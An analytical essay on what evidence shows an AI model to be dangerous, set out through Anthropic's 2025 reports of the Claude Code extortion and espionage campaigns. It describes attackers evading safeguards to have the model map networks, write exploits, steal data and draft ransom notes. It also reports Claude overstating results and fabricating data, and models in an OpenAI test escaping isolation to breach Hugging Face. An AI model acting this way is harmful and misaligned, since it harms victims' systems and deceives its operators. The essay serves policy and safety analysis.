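# Observed malicious use as the first conclusive evidence of dangerous AI capability

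## What counts as showing that a model is dangerous

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI model that could help someone cause severe harm, for example by breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. The companies that build the most advanced models look for such abilities before releasing a model to outside users. They also monitor how people use the model after release, and occasionally they find criminals or spies among the users. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported two such cases in 2025, an extortion scheme and an espionage campaign that it attributed to a state.

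Some people generalized from cases like these that tests can give reason to suspect a model is dangerous, but that decisive proof comes only after release, when somebody misuses it. If so, any rule that requires such proof will take effect only after there are victims. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "dangerous" and "proof" mean, and people use both words loosely.

### How a developer tests a model

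Anthropic's procedure for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, is a reasonable guide to how developers test for dangerous capabilities. According to the *System Card* (2025), Anthropic's report on its tests of Opus 4 and the smaller Sonnet 4, testers worked on several snapshots of each model from different points in training. Some were "helpful-only" versions, without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, because a refusal can hide an ability that a determined user might still reach. Testers gave the models tools, studied where they failed and rewrote the prompts to overcome those failures. Specialists call this work elicitation. It matters because a low score from a badly prompted model is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability.

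Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, an internal group, then wrote a capability report that included every snapshot's scores. A second team criticised the report, and the chief executive made the decision together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for the company's safety policy. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also ran their own tests before that model's release in November 2025.

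The tests differ in cost and in how much they can establish. Automated tests, made up of questions or tasks that a computer can usually mark, are the cheapest. In expert red-teaming, specialists spend days trying to get dangerous help from the model. An uplift trial compares a group of people who attempt a task with the model to a group who attempt it without. It measures uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with the other means available.

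*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's joint safety body, describes several ways developers reason from such tests. A developer can compare a new model with an older one it has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology, it probably adds no biological risk. The developer can also ask experts what usually stops a would-be attacker, such as poor laboratory skills, and test whether the model removes that obstacle. Or it can simulate a large part of an attack, with and without the model, and measure how often people succeed. Simulation relies least on guesses about the real obstacles, but it takes people, time and money.

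### Safety frameworks and thresholds

A score affects a model's release only once someone has decided how to respond to it. Developers make that decision in a safety framework, a published policy on which safeguards are needed at which level of ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Most of these policies rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, defined in advance, at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back.

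Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reached the lower one if it could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use such a weapon. It then needed a stricter set of protections, which Anthropic calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). A model reached the higher threshold if it could substantially advance the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. The policy had two more thresholds for the automation of AI research.

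Other developers use different names for much the same thing. Google DeepMind has "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without countermeasures "may pose heightened risk of severe harm", according to the definition in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists identifying these levels as its first component. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) has a High and a Critical level. OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and at the Critical level it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. These details may change, since OpenAI was rewriting the document in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

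Legislators in California, New York and the European Union built on the companies' frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. The analysis also describes Anthropic's original promise to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, if the company could not show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, it would act as though the model had passed it. A rule like this is a precautionary trigger, which applies safeguards when a developer cannot rule a capability out, even if no one has shown that the model has it. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 had passed the lower weapons threshold, but it could not clearly rule this out, so it released the model with ASL-3 protections, which it described as a higher standard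 "than we are sure is needed". In August 2026 OpenAI similarly announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a model it had not yet released.

### Ruling in and ruling out

Rule-out evidence establishes that a model lacks a given dangerous capability, and rule-in evidence establishes that the model has it. Anthropic sorted its tests under these headings in its 2025 system cards. It has since moved away from the terms, but the distinction is still useful.

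Most of Anthropic's tests that year aimed to rule out dangerous capabilities. Each used a task that any dangerous model would have to be able to do, so a model that failed was probably not dangerous in that respect. The whole industry relied on this reasoning for some years. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Lawrence Chan of METR described low scores as the developers' implicit case for safety, since a model that fails a biology quiz can hardly help with a bioweapon. This case weakens as tests become saturated, meaning that models score so high that the tests can no longer be used to distinguish between them.

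Passing such a test does not necessarily show that a model has the capability in question. One rule-out test for Opus 4.5 consisted of research tasks, some of them scaled down from projects that Anthropic's own researchers had worked on. A score below 0.6 would have made Anthropic confident that the model could not fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher there. Opus 4.5 scored 0.604, so the test could no longer rule out the capability, but a score so close to the mark hardly showed that the model could do the job. Anthropic wrote that crossing such a mark "does not automatically imply a rule-in". To decide whether the model had reached the threshold, the company relied partly on a survey of 18 employees, most of them among its heaviest users of Claude for coding. Two called the model a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with caveats, but none thought it had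 crossed the threshold, and Anthropic concluded that it had not.

Tests meant to rule in a dangerous capability have higher pass marks than tests meant to rule one out, and Anthropic considered them much harder to run because they usually involve trials with people. It did have two automated ones, both long virology exercises in which the model had to get every subtask right to succeed. A score below 50% counted towards ruling out the lower weapons threshold, a score above 80% counted towards ruling it in, and a score in between meant more testing was needed. With five attempts allowed, Opus 4 scored 83% on one exercise and 72% on the other. Opus 4.5 scored 84.5% and 91.2%.

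Even those last two scores were not conclusive under Anthropic's rules. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to weigh all the evidence, and a score above a rule-in mark was one part of it. A test labelled "rule-in" can therefore produce evidence that falls well short of ruling a capability in.

### Four claims that people run together

"The model is dangerous" can mean at least four things, and good evidence for one of them may be poor evidence for another.

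Calling a model dangerous may mean that it can do a harmful task. Opus 4.5, for example, solved one of Anthropic's simulated network challenges without assistance, which no Claude model had done before. These challenges require a model to explore a network of several machines and exploit weaknesses across them. Success shows that the model has this skill, at least under the conditions of the exercise.

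Showing that a model is dangerous may mean showing that it can do the task against real targets. Anthropic pointed out that real systems typically run more complex software than simulated ones, update quickly and resist repeated attempts at intrusion. Many also have people defending them. A simulation that leaves these things out can overstate a model's ability. It can also understate that ability, because a criminal can spend more time, buy better tools and step in whenever the model gets stuck.

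Showing that a model is dangerous may mean showing that it gives a bad actor uplift, which depends on who the actor is. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from a Washington think tank, describes each actor as standing on a ladder with some rungs already in place, such as money, expertise or equipment. The model matters to the extent that it supplies missing rungs. Two studies cited in the guide show that skill at a task does not necessarily translate into uplift. In one, non-experts with an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. The other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, found no significant effect of mid-2025 models on whether people completed the multi-stage work.

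Anthropic's own trial for Opus 4 tested only written plans. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and outside graders scored the plans. The group with ordinary internet access averaged 25% and the group that also had Opus 4 averaged 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. The result was below the lower limit, and every participant's plan contained critical failures, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out the ASL-3 threshold. With the control group at 25%, even a perfect score would have been an uplift of only 4 times, so no model could have reached the upper limit of 5 in that trial (Anthropic had an alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8). Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs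 actually measure the risk*, published soon after the release, questioned more broadly whether such tests measure the danger of real weapons at all.

Finally, it may mean that the model meets a stated threshold, which depends on what the developer wrote down as well as on what the model can do. Anthropic had no written threshold for cyber operations and listed them only as a capability under "ongoing assessment". The company explained in the Opus 4.5 card that it doubted whether a single cyberattack could be catastrophic in the policy's sense, meaning hundreds of billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. So the two campaigns of 2025 could be excellent evidence that Claude worked against real targets, but they could not show that it had crossed an Anthropic cyber threshold.

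Another weakness of real crimes as evidence is that they have no control group. Investigators can reconstruct what the attackers did with the model, but they can only estimate what the attackers would have managed with ordinary tools. So a real case is usually better evidence of whether a model works outside the laboratory than of how much uplift it gave.

### How strong "conclusive" is, in numbers

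Evidence comes in degrees, and probability theory has a standard way of measuring them. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the chance of seeing it if the model has the capability, divided by the chance of seeing it if the model lacks the capability. Bayes' rule connects this to what an observer should believe:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

As an illustration, suppose that observers start with a 20% probability that a model has some dangerous capability, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. They run a test that comes out positive for 90% of models that have the capability (90% sensitivity) and negative for 90% of models that lack it (90% specificity). A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so the odds rise to 9 × 0.25 = 2.25, which is a probability of about 69%.

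Now suppose that the developer skips the test, releases the model and waits a year. If the capability exists, there is a 30% chance that someone uses it in an attack that the developer notices and reports. If the capability does not exist, there is a 1% chance of a false report, perhaps because investigators credit the model with work that the attackers did themselves. A report has a likelihood ratio of 0.3 / 0.01 = 30, so it raises the odds from 0.25 to 7.5 and the probability from 20% to 88%.

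| What observers see | Chance if the capability exists | Chance if it does not | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive test | 90% | 10% | 9 | 69% |
| Negative test | 10% | 90% | 0.11 | 3% |
| Reported attack | 30% | 1% | 30 | 88% |
| No reported attack | 70% | 99% | 0.71 | 15% |

With these numbers, the attack is stronger evidence than the positive test that the model is dangerous, but only because false reports are rare. If the chance of a false report were 5%, the ratio would fall to 6 and the attack would be weaker evidence than the test.

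The absence of reported attacks is very weak evidence that a model is safe. A year without one lowers the probability that the model is dangerous only from 20% to 15%, and three such years, if each is independent of the others, lower it to about 8%. A single negative test lowers it more than all three years do. The absence of attacks is even weaker evidence when the developer's safeguards are better, because attackers may be failing to get past the safeguards rather than failing to get anything useful out of the model.

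Whether evidence is conclusive also depends on the probability required. If the standard is 95%, an observer who starts at 20% needs a likelihood ratio of 76, and neither the positive test nor the attack provides one that high. The attack would if the chance of a false report were below about 0.4%. Two positive tests would also meet the standard, with a combined ratio of 81, if their errors were independent. That condition is hard to meet, because two written biology tests may well miss the same things about laboratory work. A single test could also be enough if it almost never gave a false positive. Finding a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, is a plausible candidate, because once the software's maintainers have confirmed the flaw, there are few ways for the result to be wrong.

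### The argument in premises

The claim is that a model can't be proven dangerous until there is observed malicious use, meaning a documented real case in which someone used a model to do or attempt harm.

1. Tests before release are ambiguous.
2. Observed malicious use is not ambiguous.
3. Malicious use requires release.
4. Therefore, conclusive proof of a dangerous capability comes only after release.

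The conclusion follows only if premise 1 means that no test before release ever yields rule-in evidence. If tests are only usually ambiguous, then proof usually comes late, which is a more modest conclusion and calls for different policies. The argument also has to use "proof" to mean proof of the same claim throughout. Someone who faults the tests for failing to establish uplift, but then accepts a crime as proof because it hit a real target, is no longer asking whether the model provided uplift.

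The record of saturated tests and undecided results, including the one for Opus 4, supports premise 1. The evidence against it comes mainly from 2026. In April of that year, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, largely because of its hacking abilities. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), it had found and exploited zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers on its own during testing. That result looks much more like rule-in evidence than a score of 0.604 does.

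Premise 2 depends on how much of the work Claude did in the 2025 campaigns, how well it did that work, and how much of this anyone outside Anthropic could check. The misuse that developers have reported since then is also relevant. It gives some idea of how long a case takes to come to light, which is part of the 30% in the example above.

Premise 3 is nearly true by definition if "release" includes giving a model only to selected users, though a thief or an employee could misuse a model that had no outside users. A bigger problem for the argument is that a model can attack a real target without a malicious user. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal test, at least one of them unreleased, had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The incident provided evidence of what a model could do to a real target without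 anyone having to wait for a criminal to use one.

The conclusion, or at least the way people use it, is hardest to defend in biology. Even if (4) were true there, it would not follow that developers should wait for proof, in this case an attack with a biological weapon, before adding safeguards. A precautionary trigger requires only that they have failed to rule the capability out.

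## The two campaigns Anthropic reported in 2025, and what they prove

Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team, which investigates misuse of Claude, wrote both 2025 reports. In both cases the attackers used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write and run software, so the model could carry out parts of an attack as well as give advice about one. The first attacker seems to have been a lone criminal looking for money, while Anthropic attributed the second campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. People also directed the model much more closely in the first campaign.

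### The extortion campaign

The extortion case appears in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) as GTG-2002, one of the GTG numbers Anthropic gives to groups it sees misusing AI. A criminal used Claude Code to break into organisations, copy their data and threaten to publish it unless they paid. Anthropic wrote that the operation had potentially affected at least 17 organisations, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The stolen data included patient records, bank details and export-controlled documents.

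Claude had a part in every phase. It searched for organisations that might be vulnerable and sorted thousands of possible entry points by country and technology. During the break-ins, it identified important systems on the victims' live networks and collected login details. It wrote malicious software. Afterwards, it organised the stolen data, studied the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and drafted ransom notes tailored to each victim. It also planned other ways to make money, such as selling the data to other criminals or blackmailing individuals whose details were in it.

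Anthropic wrote in one passage that the ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, and in another that they occasionally exceeded $500,000, so the upper figure is best read as approximate. Gizmodo noted that it was unclear how much the hacker had extorted or how many victims had paid. It also reported that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, thought the culprit was an individual outside the United States.

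Anthropic never published an estimate of Claude's share of the work in this case. In August it emphasised the model's role, writing that Claude had made "both tactical and strategic decisions", including which data to take. But the hacker had given Claude standing instructions on which methods to prefer and which targets to prioritise. Three months later, when Anthropic compared this case with the espionage campaign, it wrote that humans had been "very much still in the loop, directing the operations". The two descriptions are compatible, but someone who read only the first would probably guess that the hacker did less.

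It is also unclear when Anthropic found the operation. In August it wrote only that it had "recently" disrupted it, and the summary on its website (Anthropic, 2025) gives no discovery date. The Hacker News (2025) dated the operation to July. Anthropic wrote in its November report that it had identified the case in June. Gizmodo reported that the operation had lasted more than three months.

These dates could all be right if the hacker started in the spring, came to Anthropic's attention in June and continued into July, although the company has not published such a sequence. In that case, there may have been more than 17 victims, because Anthropic's count covered "just the last month". Anthropic published its findings between a few weeks and almost three months after discovering the campaign.

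### The espionage campaign

Anthropic published the second case on 13 November 2025. Its full report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), labels the attackers GTG-1002. The company had noticed them in mid-September, about two months before publication, and spent the next ten days investigating, banning accounts as it found them.

Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, told Congress under oath on 17 December that Anthropic had detected the campaign within two weeks of the attackers' first confirmed offensive activity (transcript, House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

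The attackers had built software that gave tasks to many copies of Claude and collected the results. Anthropic divided the operation into six phases:

| Phase | Claude's part | The operators' part |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the campaign | Very little | Chose the targets and set up the operation |
| Surveying the targets | Mapped several organisations' systems in parallel | Very little |
| Finding weaknesses | Looked for weaknesses, wrote attack code and tested it | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack |
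| Moving through the network | Collected login details and worked out what they gave access to | Reviewed the login details and authorised access to the most sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| Keeping records | Documented the whole operation | Apparently handed continuing access to other teams |

The attackers targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) reported up to four and said that some victims had lost sensitive information. Anthropic told the newspaper that the attackers had not breached the US government, but would not say whether they had targeted it.

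Some people overstated the campaign. CyberScoop reported that the group had used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations, though that was roughly the number it targeted. At the December hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner called the campaign the first known AI-powered cyberattack on the United States, but Anthropic had not identified any victim as American, and Graham's written testimony described the targets as belonging to "foreign governments and global companies". The security firm Volexity had already spotted a China-linked group using AI that summer, and Anthropic's claim to a first was about how much of the attack ran without people.

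Anthropic also had to correct the summary it published alongside the full report, which originally gave Claude's request rate at the peak of the attack as "thousands of requests per second". The next day Anthropic changed this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second", matching the slower rate in the full report. The error matters a little because Anthropic used the speed of the requests as evidence that the model was working autonomously. Several requests per second is still too fast for someone typing instructions, so the argument still holds. But the speed shows only that the process was automatic, and the attackers' own software was responsible for some of that.

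The attribution to China rests on evidence that outsiders have mostly not seen. Graham told Congress that Anthropic was highly confident in it because of the infrastructure the attackers used to hide their access, their choice of targets and their working hours. The operators kept to the Chinese working day, took lunch breaks and observed Chinese national holidays. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy told The Wall Street Journal that tracing cyberattacks is complex and accused the United States of smearing China. A commentary in SC Media noted that no government intelligence agency had publicly corroborated the attribution. By September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) was calling the campaign "suspected state-sponsored", though that may just be house style, since it also used "suspected" for other groups. The attribution does not affect whether Claude can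 break into a network, but it matters for uplift, because a state's hackers start with more skill and money than a lone criminal does.

### What "80 to 90 percent" measures

The most widely repeated claim about the espionage case is that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic has been inconsistent about what the percentage measures. In the full report, it is a share of "tactical" work, and human operators account for 10 to 20% of "total effort". In the summary, it is a share of the whole campaign. Graham told the hearing that the attackers had automated 80 to 90% of the work that previously required humans, but the written testimony gives the figure as a share of the campaign's tasks.

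The differences matter because choosing a target is presumably strategic work, which a share of the tactical work would leave out. Anthropic wrote that it derived the figure from the campaign's tempo, request volume and activity patterns, but it did not publish the underlying counts or explain how it combined them.

The full report does include timings for two examples, which allow a rough check. For each, the human share is the human's time divided by the human's and Claude's combined time.

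| Example | Claude's time | Human time | Lowest human share | Highest human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a weakness and using it to get in | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| Extracting data from a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 1.4% | 14.3% |

The lowest human share in the first row combines two minutes of human time with four hours of Claude's, or 2 / (2 + 240). The highest combines ten minutes with one hour, or 10 / (10 + 60). These pairings are extreme. If short jobs needed short reviews and long jobs needed long ones, the human share would be between 3% and 5% in both examples, and Claude's would be at least 95%.

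That is higher than Anthropic's estimate, but the two do not conflict. The examples cover only the time people spent reviewing Claude's work and approving the next step. They leave out the time spent building the software and choosing the targets, and presumably much of the time spent checking results that turned out to be false.

The human share of the work could depend heavily on whether it includes building the software. Suppose, for illustration, that the attackers carried out the first example against all 30 targets and the second against four, with every timing in the middle of its range. Claude would have worked for 91 hours and people for just under four, a human share of 4%. If one person had also spent a 40-hour week building the software, the human share would have been about a third. A sophisticated system might well have taken longer to build. The timings therefore support the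 claim that Claude did nearly all the work within certain steps, but they can't confirm that it did 80 to 90% of the campaign.

Time is an odd way to compare a person's work with a machine's. If Claude had run twice as fast, its share of the time would have fallen, although it would have done the same work. Claude also worked on several targets in parallel, so several hours of its work could fit into one hour of the campaign.

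Effort is probably closer to what most people have in mind. One way to measure it is by how long skilled people would have needed to do Claude's part. Graham's written testimony includes a "preliminary estimate" that Claude did the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator. Taken literally, this would give Claude ten-elevenths of the effort, or 91%, slightly above the range Anthropic published. Graham did not explain how the company arrived at ten people, and hackers already used ordinary software for much of what Claude did, such as scanning networks.

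Dividing the work between Claude and the operators also leaves out a third contributor, the attackers' own program. It tracked the attack, controlled when it moved from one phase to the next, and combined results from different sessions. In the full report, Anthropic described Claude as an "execution engine" inside this larger system. Some of what Anthropic called autonomy may therefore have come from the program, which people had written in advance.

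A contributor's importance depends on what would have happened without them. According to Anthropic's summary, people intervened at perhaps four to six critical points in each hacking campaign. If each decision took as long as the reviews in the two examples, they would have taken between eight minutes and two hours in total per campaign. Yet in Anthropic's account, Claude did not move on to an attack or choose which data to keep until a person had approved it. Importance also does not have to add up to 100%, because the attack might have failed without the operators and also failed without Claude.

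The reason for the approvals is unclear. The operators may have needed them because Claude made too many mistakes to continue alone, or they may not have wanted a machine to break into a government agency unsupervised. If the second explanation is right, the approvals are weak evidence of the model's limits. Graham testified that the attack "fundamentally required" a human at several points, which fits the first explanation better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concluded that people and AI working together remained the dominant pattern in cyber operations. The House Committee on Homeland Security's hearing announcement, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), had already described the campaign more modestly than Anthropic did, calling it "AI-assisted" and "partially autonomous".

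### What the critics doubted

Many security researchers reacted badly to the November report. Some thought Anthropic had exaggerated, and a few seem to have suspected it of making things up. Some of their objections weaken the case much more than others.

Some critics questioned Anthropic's motive. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence, The Stack reported. Daniel Card, a security researcher, called the report "marketing guff". The Stack also recalled that in 2024 Anthropic's head of security claimed a Claude model could find complex vulnerabilities with trivial prompting, but Sean Heelan, another researcher, pointed out that the model appeared to have invented both the flaw and the fix.

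It is true that a company selling AI models benefits when people believe those models are powerful. But the report was not especially flattering. Anthropic admitted that attackers had got past its safeguards, that its product had helped them steal data and that the product had often got things wrong. The company also notified affected organisations and the authorities, and Graham repeated the main claims to Congress under oath. It would have been risky to invent the whole story when so many people were in a position to contradict it. Exaggeration is a more realistic worry, particularly for a figure like 80 to 90%, which depends on judgement. (LeCun was not disinterested either, since Meta released open models of its own.)

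A more serious complaint was that Anthropic gave outsiders nothing to check. Reports of this kind normally include indicators of compromise, technical traces that other organisations can look for in their own networks, but Anthropic published none for this campaign. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, suggested in a post quoted in BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) that the company did not want anyone to call it out. He had also found Anthropic's previous report odd. A researcher who writes as djnn complained that little of the information was verifiable, and Anthropic did not answer BleepingComputer's requests for technical details.

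Graham later testified that Anthropic had collected indicators and taken steps to share them with partners, including other AI developers. The company had also given indicators to the authorities after the extortion case. This may have helped defenders, but it did not let the public verify anything. Anthropic seems to have eventually accepted this criticism, since its September 2026 report includes indicators for a later espionage operation.

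Still, indicators would have settled less than the critics implied. They can help confirm that a particular group broke into a network, but they are little help in showing whether a person or an AI model was giving the commands. In October 2025, Volexity published a report, with indicators, on a different group that it believed was using AI. It warned that no single piece of evidence could prove such use, and relied on a combination of clues, such as the pace of the campaign and some nonsensical decisions. Anthropic had evidence that outsiders lacked, because it could see what the attackers had asked Claude to do. So the best evidence of Claude's role had to come from Anthropic, which had an interest in the answer, unless it let someone independent examine its records.

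Citations by other researchers do not independently confirm Anthropic's reports. *FragBench* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks spread over several sessions, lists both campaigns among cases in which AI use was "directly observed" rather than inferred. That is a fair description, but Anthropic itself made the observations.

Dan Tentler, the founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted the report for a different reason. He told Ars Technica, in *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), that he did not believe attackers were getting so much more out of these models than anyone else. He asked why the models did what the attackers wanted 90% of the time when legitimate users had to put up with flattery, refusals and nonsense.

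Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90% was Claude's share of the work. Anthropic never claimed that Claude succeeded that often, and its success rate was low. It also became harder to argue that nobody else was getting similar results. At the December hearing, Michael Coates, a security investor and former head of security at Twitter, described a new Stanford study of an AI agent that tests networks for weaknesses. The agent outperformed nine out of ten human professionals on a live network, and 82% of the vulnerabilities it reported were valid.

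Several critics pointed out that the tools were old. The attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source programs that security testers use every day, and Beaumont said they "aren't inventing something new here". Ars Technica reported that many researchers compared AI to earlier hacking toolkits, which were useful but did not make hackers much more capable. Anthropic agreed about the tools, and Graham testified that the campaign produced no fundamentally new techniques. The company argued instead that Claude could combine ordinary tools into a whole operation with little supervision. This answers the objection only by narrowing the claim, since the campaign is evidence that Claude could run familiar attacks on a large scale but not that it could invent new ones.

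Anthropic itself reported that Claude frequently overstated its results and occasionally fabricated data. Claude reported login details that did not work and described publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check everything. Nobody has published how long this took, so the checking may have used up much of the time that Claude saved. The false findings do not cast much doubt on the successful intrusions, because Anthropic wrote that its own investigation had validated them. The extortion case is less clear. Anthropic described the 17 organisations as "potentially" affected, and its account does not mention false findings, though it would be a little surprising if a similar tool had made none a few months earlier.

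SC Media's commentary put the attackers' success rate at between 10% and 17%, and Ars Technica asked what use all the automation was if so few attacks succeeded. The attackers might have done better with more traditional methods, but no one knows without a control group. The targets were also valuable and presumably better defended than most. A low success rate matters less when each attempt takes little work. An attacker who spends an hour of human time on each of 30 targets and gets into four may be satisfied. One confirmed success is enough to answer the narrow question of whether Claude could contribute to a real break-in.

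The hardest objection to answer is that the uplift was unclear. By Anthropic's account, GTG-1002 was well resourced and professionally coordinated, so it could probably have broken into some of these organisations anyway. Anthropic's best evidence to the contrary is its estimate of a ten-person team, but that is a judgement about labour saved and does not show that the group stole anything it would not otherwise have stolen. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic defined uplift as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, and tried to assess this in terms of speed, scale and depth. There is decent evidence that AI increased the espionage campaign's speed and scale, but much weaker evidence that it led to additional harm.

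The extortion case is somewhat better evidence of uplift. One person reached 17 organisations in a month, which Anthropic believed would normally take a team. But Anthropic's report does not establish how skilled this person already was, and the detailed instructions to Claude suggest they were experienced. A less famous case in the August report may be the most persuasive evidence of uplift. A different criminal sold ransomware for $400 to $1,200 and, as far as Anthropic could tell, could not have written or repaired its main components without Claude.

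### What each case establishes

The previous section distinguished four claims that people make when they call a model dangerous. The two campaigns support these claims to very different degrees. The grades below assume that Anthropic reported the basic facts honestly.

| Claim | Extortion campaign | Espionage campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Claude can do harmful tasks | Established | Established |
| Claude can do them against real targets | Established, with a person directing | Established for a few targets, with people approving key steps |
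| Claude gave the attackers uplift | Likely, but of unknown size | Likely for speed and scale, open for harm |
| Claude met a stated threshold | Open | Open |

The first two grades do not depend on the 80 to 90% figure. Even if Claude did only half the work in the espionage campaign, it still searched for weaknesses, wrote working attack code and extracted data from the networks of organisations that were trying to keep intruders out. Simulations had left doubt about whether it could do this. The campaign took place about two months before the release of Opus 4.5, the first Claude model to solve a simulated network challenge unaided. So an earlier model was already getting into real networks with the help of skilled people and purpose-built software. This is the best evidence from either campaign that misuse can reveal something tests have missed.

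Neither case proves that Claude could have carried out such an attack alone. Anthropic described the espionage campaign as the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention". That description is probably fair if human involvement is measured by time, but it is much harder to defend if involvement is measured by importance, because people chose every target and approved every attack.

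The report is strong evidence that Claude played a real part in the intrusions, because Anthropic would be very unlikely to publish an account like this otherwise. It is weak evidence that Claude gives state hackers significant uplift, because a well-resourced group could easily try a new tool, gain little from it and still break into a few networks. Suppose there is a 30% chance of seeing a case like this if Claude gives them significant uplift and a 10% chance if it does not. The likelihood ratio, as described in the previous section, is then 3, which would raise an initial probability of 20% to only 43%. These numbers are invented, but any reasonable ones would leave a lot of doubt, so on uplift, observed malicious use was about as ambiguous as the tests it is supposed to improve on.

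Anthropic had no threshold for cyber operations in 2025. Even if there had been one, the reports would have been hard to use as evidence, because thresholds apply to particular models and Anthropic named only the product, Claude Code, in its accounts of the two campaigns. Several Claude models were available at the time, so anyone using the campaigns to decide whether Opus 4, for example, needed stronger safeguards would first have had to find out whether the attackers had used it.

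## Why tests before release often leave the question open

Anthropic has not named the model used in either 2025 campaign, so outsiders cannot compare the model's test results with how it was later used. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) gives slightly more detail about later cases by naming the model families involved.

Fairly few models could have been used in the espionage campaign, however. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 and released Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September, so the attackers almost certainly did not use that model. The newest models available to them were Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, both released in May, and Opus 4.1, released in August. They may also have used an older model, or several at once, since their software ran many copies of Claude. Anthropic noticed the extortion campaign before it released Opus 4.1.

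### What Anthropic had found by September 2025

Before releasing Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Anthropic tested them mainly on capture-the-flag challenges. These are hacking exercises in which a model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Each model had 30 attempts at a challenge, and one success was enough to pass. Anthropic published the scores in five categories, which add up as follows:

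| Difficulty | Rough time for a skilled person | Opus 4 solved | Sonnet 4 solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Under 1.5 hours | 23 of 29 | 21 of 29 |
| Medium | 1.5 to 4 hours | 5 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Hard | Well over 4 hours | 3 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

Four of these challenges involved a network of several machines. Opus 4 solved two of them and Sonnet 4 solved one. Anthropic also ran Opus 4 on three cyber ranges, which are larger simulated networks, where it generally did better than the older Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic did not run Sonnet 4 on the ranges before releasing it.

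Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4 card that the model was the first Claude model to solve a network challenge unaided. Six months later it made the same claim for Opus 4.5 in almost the same words, perhaps because someone had copied the sentence from the older card. Opus 4 was probably the first, so Anthropic's tests had found this skill about four months before the espionage campaign. The campaign is therefore weaker evidence that misuse reveals what tests miss than it would be if Opus 4.5 had been the first.

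Anthropic concluded in May that neither model had "catastrophically risky capabilities in the cyber domain". Neither campaign contradicted this, since the damage was far less than what Anthropic meant by a catastrophe. But a model well below that standard can still help someone rob 17 organisations.

Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, but the company informally used the names of its safety levels to describe cyber capabilities. An "ASL-3" cyber capability meant substantial help for unsophisticated attackers, or the ability to multiply the work of elite ones. One example was a model that let elite hackers run many attacks in parallel, possibly with the help of software designed by experts. GTG-1002 did something close to this four months later, though Anthropic had more destructive attacks in mind. Anthropic set threshold scores for many of its biology tests, but the card gives no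 score at which a model would have reached ASL-3 in cyber, so someone would have had to judge what the results meant.

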